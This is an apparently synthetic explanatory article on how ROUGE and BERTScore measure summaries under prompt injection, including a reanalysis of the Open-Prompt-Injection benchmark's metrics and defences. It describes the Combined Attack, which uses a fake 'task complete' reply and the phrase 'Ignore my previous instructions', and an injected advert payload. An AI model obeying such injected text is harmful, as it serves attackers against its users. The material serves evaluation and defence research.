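# ROUGE and BERTScore as measures of summary quality under prompt injection

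## How the scores are computed and what they compare

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that use large language models. An attacker puts instructions in a document, web page or email that the model will later process, and the model may follow them instead of the user's instructions. When the user asks for a summary, summarizing is the target task, and the injected task is whatever the attacker asks for, such as adding an advertising line or a false claim. The model produces the clean output from the original document and the attacked output from the same document with the injection added.

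Many researchers who test attacks and defences use ROUGE or BERTScore to score the effect on summaries across hundreds or thousands of documents. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the words or word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues proposed in *BERTScore* (2019), compares the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents each word in its context. In the usual set-up, one text is the model's output and the other is a reference summary of the same document, typically written by a person.

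ROUGE and BERTScore are popular mostly for practical reasons. Summarisation datasets already pair documents with reference summaries, so nobody has to read the outputs. The scores take little computation, and repeating the calculation on the same two texts with the same settings gives the same number, which isn't guaranteed with human graders or an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs). The metrics are also used outside summarisation. The organisers of LongEval, a shared task in answering scientific questions, used them as headline metrics against a hidden set of gold answers, according to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams. However, popularity is weak evidence of validity. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, wrote that he was not aware of any solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in the real world.

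### ROUGE-N: shared words and word pairs

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares word pairs. For each n-gram g, let c_o(g) be the number of times it occurs in the output and c_r(g) the number of times it occurs in the reference. The number of matches is

$$m=\sum_{g}\min\big(c_o(g),\,c_r(g)\big)$$

Write |o| for the number of n-grams in the output and |r| for the number in the reference. Then

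$$P=\frac{m}{|o|},\qquad R=\frac{m}{|r|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2m}{|o|+|r|}$$

Precision (P) is the share of the output that also occurs in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference that also occurs in the output. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two.

Taking the minimum in the match count is called clipping. Without it, an output of "the" repeated fifty times would have perfect precision against any reference that contains "the" once. With clipping, the fifty copies count as one match. Anyone who reimplements ROUGE from the description by Zhang and colleagues could miss this step, because their simplified notation counts an n-gram as matched if it occurs anywhere in the other text, regardless of how often.

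Lin defined ROUGE-N as a recall measure, and the R in the name stands for "recall-oriented", but papers now often report F1 instead. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that it uses F1 to balance faithfulness to the reference against coverage of its content. If a paper reports only "ROUGE-1", the reader has to find out whether the score is recall, precision or F1. For prompt injection, this choice can greatly change the result.

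Take this reference summary of ten words: "the council approved repairs to the harbour bridge on tuesday". Four outputs compete for a score against it:

- (a) a faithful summary: "the council approved harbour bridge repairs on tuesday"
- (b) a false summary: "the council rejected harbour bridge repairs on tuesday"
- (c) the faithful summary with a preface: "here is a summary of the document the council approved harbour bridge repairs on tuesday"
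- (d) the faithful summary with an advert: "the council approved harbour bridge repairs on tuesday visit our site for a free prize"

The faithful summary has eight words, and all of them occur in the reference. The reference has "the" twice and the output has it once, so that word earns one match and the total is eight. Precision is 8/8 = 1.00, recall is 8/10 = 0.80, and F1 is 16/18 = 0.89. (Under the unclipped count, the single "the" in the output would satisfy both copies in the reference, and recall would come out at 0.90.)

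Changing "approved" to "rejected" removes one match without changing the length, so the false summary has precision 7/8, recall 7/10 and F1 14/18 = 0.78. The preface adds seven words, one of which, "the", matches the second "the" of the reference, so nine of the fifteen words match. The advert also adds seven words, but none of them match.

| Output | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
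|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) faithful | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| (b) false | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 14/18 = 0.78 |
| (c) preface | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 18/25 = 0.72 |
| (d) advert | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 16/25 = 0.64 |

The false summary reverses the council's decision, so anyone who wanted to know what the council did would rank it last. F1 ranks it second, above a true summary whose only fault is a polite opening. Recall alone ranks the prefaced summary first, at 0.90, and the summary with the advert ties with the faithful one. Recall measures only how much of the reference appears in the output, so added text can never lower it.

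A seven-word preface has a large effect on the toy sentences' scores because the sentences are short, but the ordering of the scores does not depend on that. Suppose an output and its reference have L words between them and share m. Turning one matched word into a wrong one gives an F1 of 2(m − 1)/L, and adding k words that match nothing gives 2m/(L + k). The addition lowers F1 more whenever k is greater than L/(m − 1). For the faithful summary, that threshold is 18/7, or about 2.6 words. For a more realistic output of 55 words against a reference of 60, with 40 matches, it is 115/39, or about 2.9. In both cases, three words of harmless padding lower F1 more than one wrong word that reverses a fact. The effects are smaller in the longer pair, where F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.68 with one wrong word, or to 0.66 with a seven-word preface that matches nothing.

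ROUGE-2 is more sensitive to wording. The reference contains nine word pairs and the faithful summary seven, of which four match: "the council", "council approved", "harbour bridge" and "on tuesday". F1 is 8/16 = 0.50. The faithful summary leaves out almost nothing but scores only half the maximum, mainly because it has "harbour bridge repairs" where the reference has "repairs to the harbour bridge". The false summary does not match "council approved", so it has three matches and an F1 of 6/16 = 0.38. The preface and the advert each bring the output to fourteen word pairs without adding a match, so F1 is 8/23 = 0.35 in both cases.

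### ROUGE-L: the longest shared sequence

ROUGE-L replaces the count of n-grams with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. If that length is ℓ, and |o| and |r| are now the lengths of the two texts in words, then

$$P_L=\frac{\ell}{|o|},\qquad R_L=\frac{\ell}{|r|},\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P_L R_L}{R_L+\beta^2 P_L}$$

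Values of β above 1 move the result towards recall, and β = 1 gives the ordinary F1, which is again 2ℓ/(|o| + |r|).

The faithful summary's longest shared sequence is the seven words "the council approved harbour bridge on tuesday". It excludes "repairs" because that word comes before "harbour bridge" in the reference and after it in the output. Precision is 7/8, recall 7/10 and F1 14/18 = 0.78. The false summary shares six words in order, for an F1 of 12/18 = 0.67. Neither the preface nor the advert lengthens the shared sequence. The extra "the" in the preface doesn't add a match here because the second "the" of the reference comes after "approved", while the preface comes before it. The text with the preface and the text with the advert both have an F1 of 14/25 = 0.56.

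| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) faithful | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| (b) false | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| (c) preface | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| (d) advert | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

All three versions of ROUGE score the false summary higher than the true summary with a preface. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also give the same score whether the added text is a courteous opening or an attacker's advertisement, because each adds seven words and no matches that these versions count. ROUGE-1 scores the two 0.08 apart, but only because one of them happens to share the word "the" with the reference.

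When ROUGE-L is computed over a whole text, it depends on the order of the sentences as well as the order of words within them. If the reference reads "the council approved repairs. work starts in may." and the output has the same two sentences in reverse order, the longest common subsequence is four of the eight words, so F1 is 0.50 even though the content is identical. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* describes ROUGE-Lsum, a variant for multi-sentence summaries, as splitting both texts into sentences, finding the longest common subsequence for each pair of sentences and aggregating the results. ROUGE-Lsum gives the reordered summary a score of 1.00. Two papers that both report "ROUGE-L" may therefore have measured slightly different things, and the difference will be largest when a defence rearranges the summary.

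None of these variants gives credit for synonyms. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares the reference "The weather is cold today" with the output "It is freezing today". The only shared words are "is" and "today", so ROUGE-1 recall is 2/5 = 0.40, ROUGE-2 is zero, and ROUGE-L has precision 0.50, recall 0.40 and an F1 of about 0.44. The scores would be the same if the output had an unrelated word such as "purple" in place of "freezing".

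### BERTScore: matching by similarity

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore with this problem in mind. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" scores higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" on BLEU, the standard word-overlap score in machine translation, although only the second means the same as the reference. ROUGE-1 F1 also gives the first sentence the higher score, at 4/9 = 0.44 against 2/8 = 0.25.

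The remedy is to let tokens match by degrees. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.) A pretrained model such as BERT or its relative RoBERTa reads each text and produces a vector for every token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different one from "bank" in a sentence about loans. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Each token of the reference then goes with the most similar token of the output, and the average of those best similarities is recall. The same step from the output's side gives precision:

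$$R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i\in r}\max_{j\in o}\cos(\mathbf r_i,\mathbf o_j),\qquad P_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{j\in o}\max_{i\in r}\cos(\mathbf r_i,\mathbf o_j)$$

F1 is the harmonic mean, as before. The arithmetic is easy to follow on a tiny case with invented similarities. Let the reference be "repairs approved" and the output "council backed repairs":

| | council | backed | repairs |
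|---|---|---|---|
| repairs | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| approved | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Recall is the average of the best values in each row, (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90, and precision is the average of the best values in each column, (0.50 + 0.85 + 0.95)/3 = 0.77. These give a BERTScore F1 of 0.83. ROUGE-1 has only one match, "repairs", so its F1 is 2/5 = 0.40.

This matching is greedy, meaning that each token is paired with its best match even if another token is already paired with it, so BERTScore has no equivalent of clipping. In the harbour example, both copies of "the" in the reference can pair with the one "the" in the faithful summary. If a summary repeated itself, every repetition would also have a good match.

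BERTScore's matching ignores position, but word order still has some influence because the vectors carry context. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word, so their ROUGE-1 score is 1.00. Zhang and colleagues tested several metrics on a set of sentences scrambled in this way, measuring how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE-L scored 0.536 and BERTScore F1 scored 0.685, which is better but still far from reliable.

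The formula has an optional weight for rare words. With M reference texts, the inverse document frequency (idf) of a token w is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}$$

In a set of 1,000 references, a word that occurs in 990 has an idf weight of about 0.01, and a word that occurs in five has a weight of about 5.3. Weighted recall multiplies each reference token's best similarity by its idf weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights, so "harbour" and "bridge" count for much more than "the". In the original experiments, the weighting helped with image captions but made little consistent difference to translations. Zhang and colleagues left it off for most of their tests.

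Rescaling needs more attention from anyone reading a table of results. Cosines can in principle run from −1 to 1, but in practice BERTScore values crowd into a narrow band near the top. The package page for *BERTScore* acknowledges that with RoBERTa models the scores of good and bad examples are very similar, even where the ranking is correct. The fix is a baseline b, the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences, and a linear stretch:

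$$\hat F=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

The same formula applies to precision and recall, each with its own baseline. In the documentation of *bert-score 0.3.13*, the sample files have an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences would therefore score about 0.83 with that model, and an unscaled 0.90 corresponds to only about 0.41 after rescaling. Rescaling also multiplies differences by about six, so a drop of 0.01 between a clean and an attacked condition becomes a drop of 0.06. It never changes which of two outputs scores higher, but raw and rescaled BERTScores are not comparable, and neither are scores from different models or different layers of one model. The package prints a code with each result that records the model, layer, weighting and version, and scores reported without those details are hard to compare with others.

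BERTScore takes modest computing time. On a consumer graphics card of the time, Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 pairs a second. A translation test set of 2,998 sentences took 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for a common BLEU program.

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" compares the score with human judgements on machine translation and image captioning, using outputs from 363 systems. On single sentences translated from German into English, for example, the rank correlation with human judgements was 0.550 for BERTScore F1 and 0.415 for BLEU. The paper recommends F1 as more reliable than precision or recall, at least for translation. In captioning, however, recall correlated with one human measure at 0.888 across twelve systems, compared with 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. The best choice among the three values therefore depends on the task, and the paper did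 not test summarisation.

The false harbour-bridge summary differs from the faithful one in one word of eight, with "rejected" in place of "approved". If the best match for "rejected" had a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.95 for "approved", BERTScore precision would fall by 0.20/8 = 0.025, give or take small shifts in the neighbouring vectors. Opposites tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so BERTScore may rate a false summary almost as highly as a faithful one. Tests on corrupted summaries have since found this weakness in practice.

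### Three comparisons under one name

ROUGE and BERTScore can compare any two texts, and studies of prompt injection use different texts as the reference. Scores with the same name therefore measure different things across these studies.

Comparing an output with the reference summary measures utility, which is how well the model does the target task, with or without an attack, so higher is better for the user. On clean outputs, the score indicates how much a defence degrades ordinary use. On attacked outputs, it indicates how much of the requested summary survives. An output scores high when it shares a lot of wording with one person's summary of the document, but it can still get the main fact wrong, as the false summary does. A low score is just as ambiguous, since two good summaries can share few words, and readers have preferred news summaries to which ROUGE gave low scores.

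Comparing the attacked output with the clean output measures disturbance, meaning how much the injection changed the summary. This comparison needs no reference, so it suits web pages and emails that nobody has summarised by hand. A high score means that the injection changed little, but it doesn't measure quality, and a useless summary that stays the same under attack scores 1.00. A low score may result from a successful attack or merely from a different choice of words. Many models pick their words partly at random, so two clean runs on the same document will differ. The score between those two runs is therefore the baseline for judging disturbance. A disturbance score of 0.70 is alarming if clean runs agree at 0.95, but unremarkable if they agree at 0.72.

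Comparing the attacked output with the injected task's answer measures attack success, so a high score is bad for the user. If the attacker's hidden text asks the model to add "visit our site for a free prize", that sentence becomes the reference. All seven of its words occur in the output with the advert, so recall is 1.00, precision is 7/15 and F1 is 14/22 = 0.64.

The table below gives the ROUGE-1 F1 score for each text, with the faithful summary used as the clean output. The last row is a complete hijack, where the output is only the advert.

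| Output | Against the reference (utility) | Against the clean output (disturbance) | Against the injected answer (attack success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) faithful | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (b) false | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| (c) preface | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| (d) advert | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| advert alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The preface and the advert have the same value in the disturbance column, so comparing an output with the clean output cannot on its own identify an attack, whereas comparing it with the injected answer can, at least in this case. The 0.09 for the preface comes from the word "a", since common words produce some overlap between unrelated texts.

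Length is one difficulty in measuring attack success. If the model writes a 60-word summary and then adds the same seven-word advert, the attack has fully succeeded. Recall against the injected answer stays at 1.00, but F1 drops to 14/74 = 0.19 if the summary itself shares no words with the advert. Recall or a plain search for the sentence is therefore better than F1 at detecting a short payload in a long summary.

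Attacks that alter a fact need another precaution, which is to score the clean output against the injected answer as well. For example, hidden text might ask the model to report that the council rejected the repairs. If the model obeys and writes that sentence, its output scores 1.00 against the injected answer. But a faithful summary from a model that ignored the attack would still score 7/8 = 0.88. Without the clean output's score for comparison, 0.88 would look like a near-total success for the attacker.

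Attack success rate (ASR) is a different quantity again. It is the share of attacked runs in which the model carries out the injected task:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{attacked runs in which the model carries out the injected task}}{\text{all attacked runs}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the attack succeeds, so 50 successes in 200 runs give an ASR of 25%. An overlap score measures how closely each summary matches the injected answer, and deciding whether a run counts as a success still requires a threshold, an exact string match or an LLM judge. The average overlap score can't replace the ASR because different outcomes can produce the same average. Ten runs with one complete hijack and nine untouched summaries can average 0.10, and so can ten harmless runs that each share a few common words with the injected answer. The ASR is 10% in the first case and 0% in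 the second.

Utility and ASR also do not add up to a fixed total. The output with the advert does both tasks, while a refusal such as "i cannot summarise this document" does neither and scores 0.00 in every column of the table. A defence that returned this refusal for every document would reduce the ASR to zero but produce no summaries.

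## Open-Prompt-Injection: ROUGE-1 as a measure of both attack and defence

*Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that uses ROUGE-1 in two ways. When an attacker's hidden text asks for a summary, the score measures how well the attack worked. When a user asks for a summary and there is no attack, it measures how much a defence reduces summary quality. The code is public under the name Open-Prompt-Injection. The summarisation scores are low in both cases. The low attack scores don't show that summarisation is hard to inject once they are compared with the highest score the attack could have reached. Whether the low defence scores mean that every defence ruins summarisation depends on how long the defended summaries were, and the published results contain only average scores.

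The benchmark has seven tasks. In five, the answer is a label: whether two sentences are equivalent, whether a text is hateful, whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence expresses a positive sentiment, and whether a text message is spam. Liu and colleagues score these by accuracy. The other two tasks require the model to write something. They score grammar correction by GLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a corrected sentence, and summarisation by ROUGE-1. The summarisation dataset, Gigaword, pairs the opening sentence of a news article with the article's headline, which serves as the reference summary. The summarisation prompt sets a limit of 10 words.

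Each task serves both as the target task and as the injected task, which makes 49 combinations. In one of them, a user asks whether a text message is spam, and the message contains a request to summarise a news sentence. For each task, the researchers drew 100 examples as target data and a different 100 as injected data.

They compared five attacks. The simplest just appends the injected instruction and its data to the target data. The strongest on average, Combined Attack, separates the target data from the injected instruction with a line break, a fake reply ("Answer: task complete"), another line break and the sentence "Ignore my previous instructions." The results below all come from Combined Attack.

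### PNA, ASV and MR

The benchmark has three measures for attacks and for defences that try to prevent them. All three use the task's ordinary score, M, which is ROUGE-1 for summarisation. Let f be the model, s an instruction, x the data and y the correct answer, and let ⊕ denote concatenation of texts.

Performance under no attacks (PNA) is the average score when the model receives an instruction and clean data:

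$$\text{PNA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}M\big(f(s\oplus x),\,y\big)$$

Here D is the set of examples. PNA-T is the score on the target task, and a drop in PNA-T after someone installs a defence shows how much the defence harms performance in ordinary use. PNA-I is the score on the injected task, and it shows how well the model does the attacker's task when asked to do it directly.

Attack success value (ASV) is the average score on the injected task under attack. Write x̃ for the target data with the injection added, and use the subscripts t and e for the target and injected tasks. Over N pairs of examples,

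$$\text{ASV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum M_e\big(f(s_t\oplus\tilde x),\,y_e\big)$$

Matching rate (MR) replaces the correct answer with the model's own answer to the injected task when it receives that task directly:

$$\text{MR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum M_e\big(f(s_t\oplus\tilde x),\,f(s_e\oplus x_e)\big)$$

The 100 target examples and 100 injected examples can form 10,000 pairs. To save computation, the researchers sampled 100 of them to calculate each ASV and MR value.

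When the injected task is summarization, ASV is the ROUGE-1 score between the attacked output and the human-written headline for the attacker's news sentence. MR is the ROUGE-1 score between the attacked output and the headline the same model writes when given that sentence directly.

ASV is easily confused with attack success rate (ASR). They differ even for tasks with labels, because a model that follows the injected instruction but picks the wrong label adds nothing to ASV. In an earlier version of the paper, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.50, no better than guessing, when asked directly whether one sentence follows from another. With this as the injected task and spam detection as the target task, ASV was also 0.50, but MR was 1.00 because the attacked model gave the same answer as the directly prompted model every time. The attack worked perfectly, but the model was bad at the injected task.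 Liu and colleagues introduced MR to separate the success of the attack from the model's ability to do the task.

None of the three measures scores the target task under attack. A defended summariser with a low ASV may have produced the summary the user wanted, a refusal or nonsense, and the benchmark scores all of these roughly the same.

### Injected summarisation and its ceiling

With GPT-4 and no defence, the ASV ranges from 0.38 to 0.42 for injected summarisation, depending on the target task, and from 0.90 to 0.97 for injected sentiment analysis. By these figures, an attacker who wants a summary appears to fail more than half the time.

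However, GPT-4 scores only 0.41 on the same summarisation task when asked to do it directly. A headline is one of many possible short summaries, and for a 10-word output and an 8-word headline, an F1 of 0.41 corresponds to between three and four shared words. Liu and colleagues note that PNA-I is an upper bound on ASV. In practice the bound is approximate because the two averages come from different draws of examples, and a few ASVs slightly exceed it. The following table shows GPT-4's results averaged over the seven target tasks, along with ASV divided by PNA-I.

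| Injected task | PNA-I | Mean ASV | ASV ÷ PNA-I | Mean MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Grammar correction | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Hate detection | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Natural language inference | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Spam detection | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Summarisation | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

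Injected summarisation is as successful as injected sentiment analysis when each is measured relative to its ceiling. Their raw ASVs differ by 0.53 because the correct answer is a label in sentiment analysis and a headline in summarisation.

The same correction applies to averages across tasks. GPT-4's average ASV over all 49 combinations is about 0.75, and the average ceiling is only 0.76, so the attack was almost as effective as it could be. Reading 0.75 as a success rate of three in four would understate this.

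Across all ten models in the study, summarisation has the lowest ASV (0.34) and MR (0.67) of the seven injected tasks, and sentiment analysis has the highest (0.89 and 0.90). Liu and colleagues suspect that summarisation is harder to inject because it is a more challenging task. Their full results for individual models allow a test of this. If summarisation resisted injection, its ASV would fall further below the ceiling than the ASV for sentiment analysis does.

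| Model | PNA-I, summarisation | Mean ASV | ASV ÷ PNA-I | Mean MR | ASV ÷ PNA-I, sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Bard | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna-33b | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

On these five models, the attack reaches an average of 99% of the ceiling for summarisation and 95% for sentiment analysis. The percentage for summarisation is slightly lower than for sentiment analysis with Bard and Flan-UL2, and much higher with Vicuna-33b. The models score lower on summarisation, but these results give no sign that an attacker has more trouble making them summarise.

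The ratio picks up real failures. When Flan-UL2's target task is grammar correction, the ASV is 0.32 against a ceiling of 0.47 for injected summarisation, and 0.59 against 0.95 for injected spam detection. Something about that target task made Flan-UL2 harder to divert, as measured by both kinds of score.

MR has its own ceiling, because the same model can summarise the same sentence twice in different words. The ceiling on ASV can't explain the low MR, since MR doesn't depend on how well the model's summary matches the human headline. Bard best illustrates the effect of rewording. If its MR of 0.57 meant that 57% of attacks succeeded and the rest scored zero, its ASV would be about 0.57 × 0.38 = 0.22, but it is 0.36. For Flan-UL2, the same reasoning predicts 0.28, but the actual ASV is 0.44. The attacked outputs are nearly as close to the human headlines as the direct outputs are, so most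 of the shortfall in MR must come from rewording.

Randomness in the models is probably a small part of this. Liu and colleagues fixed the random seed for open models and used a low temperature, which limits random word choice, for closed ones. The two outputs still come from different prompts, one of which contains the user's instruction, the target data and the attack text. A headline can vary much more than a label under these conditions. Interpreting an MR of 0.67 would require knowing how closely a model's outputs match before and after a harmless change to the prompt.

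ASV is also misleading for ranking models by vulnerability. For injected summaries, Flan-UL2 has a higher ASV than GPT-4 (0.44 against 0.40), yet GPT-4 is closer to its ceiling and has a much higher MR. Flan-UL2 scores higher because its summaries share more words with Gigaword headlines. Liu and colleagues report that attacks work better on larger models, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and average ASV. Part of that correlation could arise because larger models are better at the injected tasks. But the correlation between size and MR is about the same (0.64), which makes it less likely that ability explains all of it.

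### The score that a failed attack leaves

To turn an ASV into something like a success rate, one also needs the floor, the score when the model ignores the attack completely. When the injected task is summarisation, the floor depends on the target task.

If the user asked for a label, a failed attack leaves an output such as "spam", which shares no words with a news headline. In such cases, injected summarisation scores between about 0.00 and 0.04 in the appendix tables of Liu and colleagues, where defences block many of the attacks. In an undefended example from the earlier version of the paper, Llama-2-7b-chat, used as the spam detector, almost entirely ignored the injected request to summarise. The ASV was 0.04 and the MR was 0.08, against a PNA-I of 0.27.

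The floor can be higher if the user asked for text. When both tasks are summarisation and the attack fails, the model summarises the user's sentence. That summary is unrelated to the reference headline for the injected task, but the two may share a word like "to" or "in". One shared word between a 10-word output and an 8-word headline gives an F1 of 2/18 = 0.11. If half of the pairs share one word and the other half share none, the floor is about 0.06.

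Suppose that each attack either succeeds fully or fails fully. With a success rate p, a ceiling c and a floor b,

$$\text{ASV}=p\,c+(1-p)\,b\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\text{ASV}-b}{c-b}$$

For GPT-4, an ASV of 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.41 and a floor of 0.02 gives p = 0.38/0.39, or 97%. The lowest of GPT-4's seven values is 0.38, with grammar correction as the target task. Because the target output for that task is a full sentence, a floor of 0.05 is more reasonable, which gives p = 0.33/0.36, or 92%. These are estimates from averages and shouldn't replace a count of actual successes, but they are far closer to the truth than reading an ASV of 0.38 as a 38% success rate.

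The floor matters little when most attacks succeed, but a lot once a defence works. An ASV of 0.04 is about a tenth of GPT-4's ceiling, so dividing by the ceiling alone suggests that one attack in ten succeeded, whereas a floor of 0.04 would mean that none did.

### Five defences and one fall in ROUGE-1

The other use of ROUGE-1 is to measure what a defence costs when there is no attack. Liu and colleagues tested five defences that try to prevent the model from following injected text, all with GPT-4:

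- Paraphrasing has the model rewrite the data before it does the task.
- Retokenisation splits rarer words into smaller pieces, so that the wording of an attack loses its effect.
- Delimiters put the data between sets of three single quotation marks.
- Sandwich prevention adds a reminder after the data, beginning "Remember, your task is to", followed by the original instruction.
- Instructional prevention adds a warning to the instruction that malicious users may try to change it.

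The table gives the results with summarisation as the target task. The ASV column averages over the seven injected tasks, so it mixes accuracy, GLEU and ROUGE-1.

| Defence | PNA-T (ROUGE-1, no attack) | Mean ASV under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Retokenisation | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Delimiters | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Sandwich prevention | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Instructional prevention | 0.23 | 0.73 |

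Every defence lowers the score by about 40%, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop. Assuming that the scores of single headlines have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is plausible for texts this short, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.02. GPT-4's undefended scores on the target and injected samples, 0.38 and 0.41, differ by about that much.

Delimiters, sandwich prevention and instructional prevention look like poor choices for a summariser, because they lower ROUGE-1 by 0.14 to 0.16 and barely reduce ASV. They can protect other target tasks much better. For hate detection, for example, instructional prevention cuts the average ASV from 0.74 to 0.13. Paraphrasing is the only one of the five defences that stops most attacks on the summariser, so it matters in practice whether its drop in ROUGE-1 reflects worse summaries.

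Liu and colleagues report that the average change in PNA-T over the seven tasks is −0.06 for sandwich prevention and −0.02 for instructional prevention, but these figures match the sums of the seven changes in their table. The averages are about −0.01 and 0.00. For both defences, the net loss comes entirely from summarisation, because the changes on the other six tasks add up to a slight gain. If summarisation's lower ROUGE-1 reflects only a change in output style, the benchmark provides no evidence that either defence harms performance overall.

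Liu and colleagues explain the losses separately for each defence. They say that paraphrasing clean data makes the model less accurate, and that retokenisation damages the data by randomly dropping tokens. Delimiters change the structure of the data, so the model interprets it differently. In the sandwich and instructional defences, the model treats the extra instructions as part of the text and summarises them too.

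The last of these explanations suits sandwich prevention, where the reminder comes right after the news sentence. It is less convincing for instructional prevention, because the warning is part of the instruction, and the researchers sent GPT-4 the instruction and the data as separate messages. The explanation for retokenisation is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, which leaves common words intact and breaks rare ones into pieces. GPT-4 handled retokenised text well enough in grammar correction, where its score rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and in sentiment analysis, where it fell only from 0.96 to 0.94.

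All five scores lie between 0.22 and 0.24, although the interventions are very different: rewriting the article, breaking up its words, quoting it, adding a reminder and adding a warning. Five separate kinds of damage would probably lower the score by different amounts, so the similarity suggests a common cause.

### Longer outputs as a rival explanation

One possible explanation is that the defences led GPT-4 to write longer summaries, or to put an introductory phrase in front of them, without making the content worse. The published averages can't confirm this, but the arithmetic shows that a small amount of extra text would be enough to explain the scores.

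If an 18-word output shares five words with an 8-word headline, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 5/(18 + 8) = 10/26 = 0.38. If the output grows to 35 words with the same five matches, F1 is 10/43 = 0.23. The extra length alone lowers the score by as much as GPT-4's fell.

However, an 18-word output already breaks the prompt's limit of 10 words, so it may not be the right starting point. The number of matches cancels out as long as it stays constant:

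$$\frac{F_1^{\text{new}}}{F_1^{\text{old}}}=\frac{|o_{\text{old}}|+|r|}{|o_{\text{new}}|+|r|}$$

For the score to fall from 0.38 to 0.23, the combined length of output and headline has to grow by a factor of 0.38/0.23 = 1.65. If the output starts at 10 words, the total has to grow from 18 words to about 30, which makes the output 22 words long. A seven-word opening such as "here is a summary of the text" would account for more than half of the increase, and would by itself lower the score to 0.27 if none of its words matched the headline.

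The word limit is the best argument against the hypothesis. All five defences keep the original instruction, and sandwich prevention repeats it after the data. For the hypothesis to hold, GPT-4's summaries would have had to average more than twice the limit in all five set-ups, while staying close to it without a defence. That could happen if the added text distracted the model from the limit, but quoting a sentence wouldn't obviously have that effect.

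A change of wording can lower the score without making the summary longer. At 10 words of output, an F1 of 0.38 corresponds to 3.4 matches and 0.23 to 2.1 matches, a fall of 1.3 or 1.4 shared words per summary. Paraphrasing could very plausibly cause a fall of that size. Headlines often reuse words from the article's first sentence, and a model that sees only a rewritten sentence has fewer of those words to reuse. It might write "authorities back overhaul" where the headline has "council approves repairs", and a faithful summary would lose points for such synonyms. A paraphrase can also lose facts, which would lower the score in the same way.

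Other results in the study make it more plausible that something besides summary quality affects the scores. Vicuna-33b and Llama-2-13b-chat score 0.26 and 0.28 on the injected sample with no defence, so GPT-4's defended scores are only slightly below the normal level of weaker chat models. Flan-UL2 scores 0.47, the highest of the five models in the table above and well ahead of GPT-4. Flan-UL2 is unlikely to be the better summariser, but a terser, more headline-like style would explain its lead.

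GPT-4's undefended PNA-I on summarisation is 0.25 or 0.26 in the earlier version of the paper and 0.41 in the current one, while the values for Vicuna-33b and Llama-2-13b-chat are the same in both. Some change in the GPT-4 runs, perhaps in the prompt, the interface or the model version, therefore moved the score by about 0.15, as much as any defence did. The earlier figure is also close to the current defended scores, so the undefended and defended runs may have differed in more than the defence, although nothing in the results shows that they did.

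In grammar correction, the other task with an overlap score, GPT-4's GLEU drops from 0.48 to 0.00 when quotation marks surround the sentence as delimiters. A change in the form of the answer, or a problem in how the scoring code handled it, seems more likely than a complete loss of GPT-4's ability to correct English, especially as its accuracy on hate detection rose from 0.79 to 0.88 with the same defence. Grammar correction and summarisation together account for more than the entire net loss that the benchmark attributes to delimiters.

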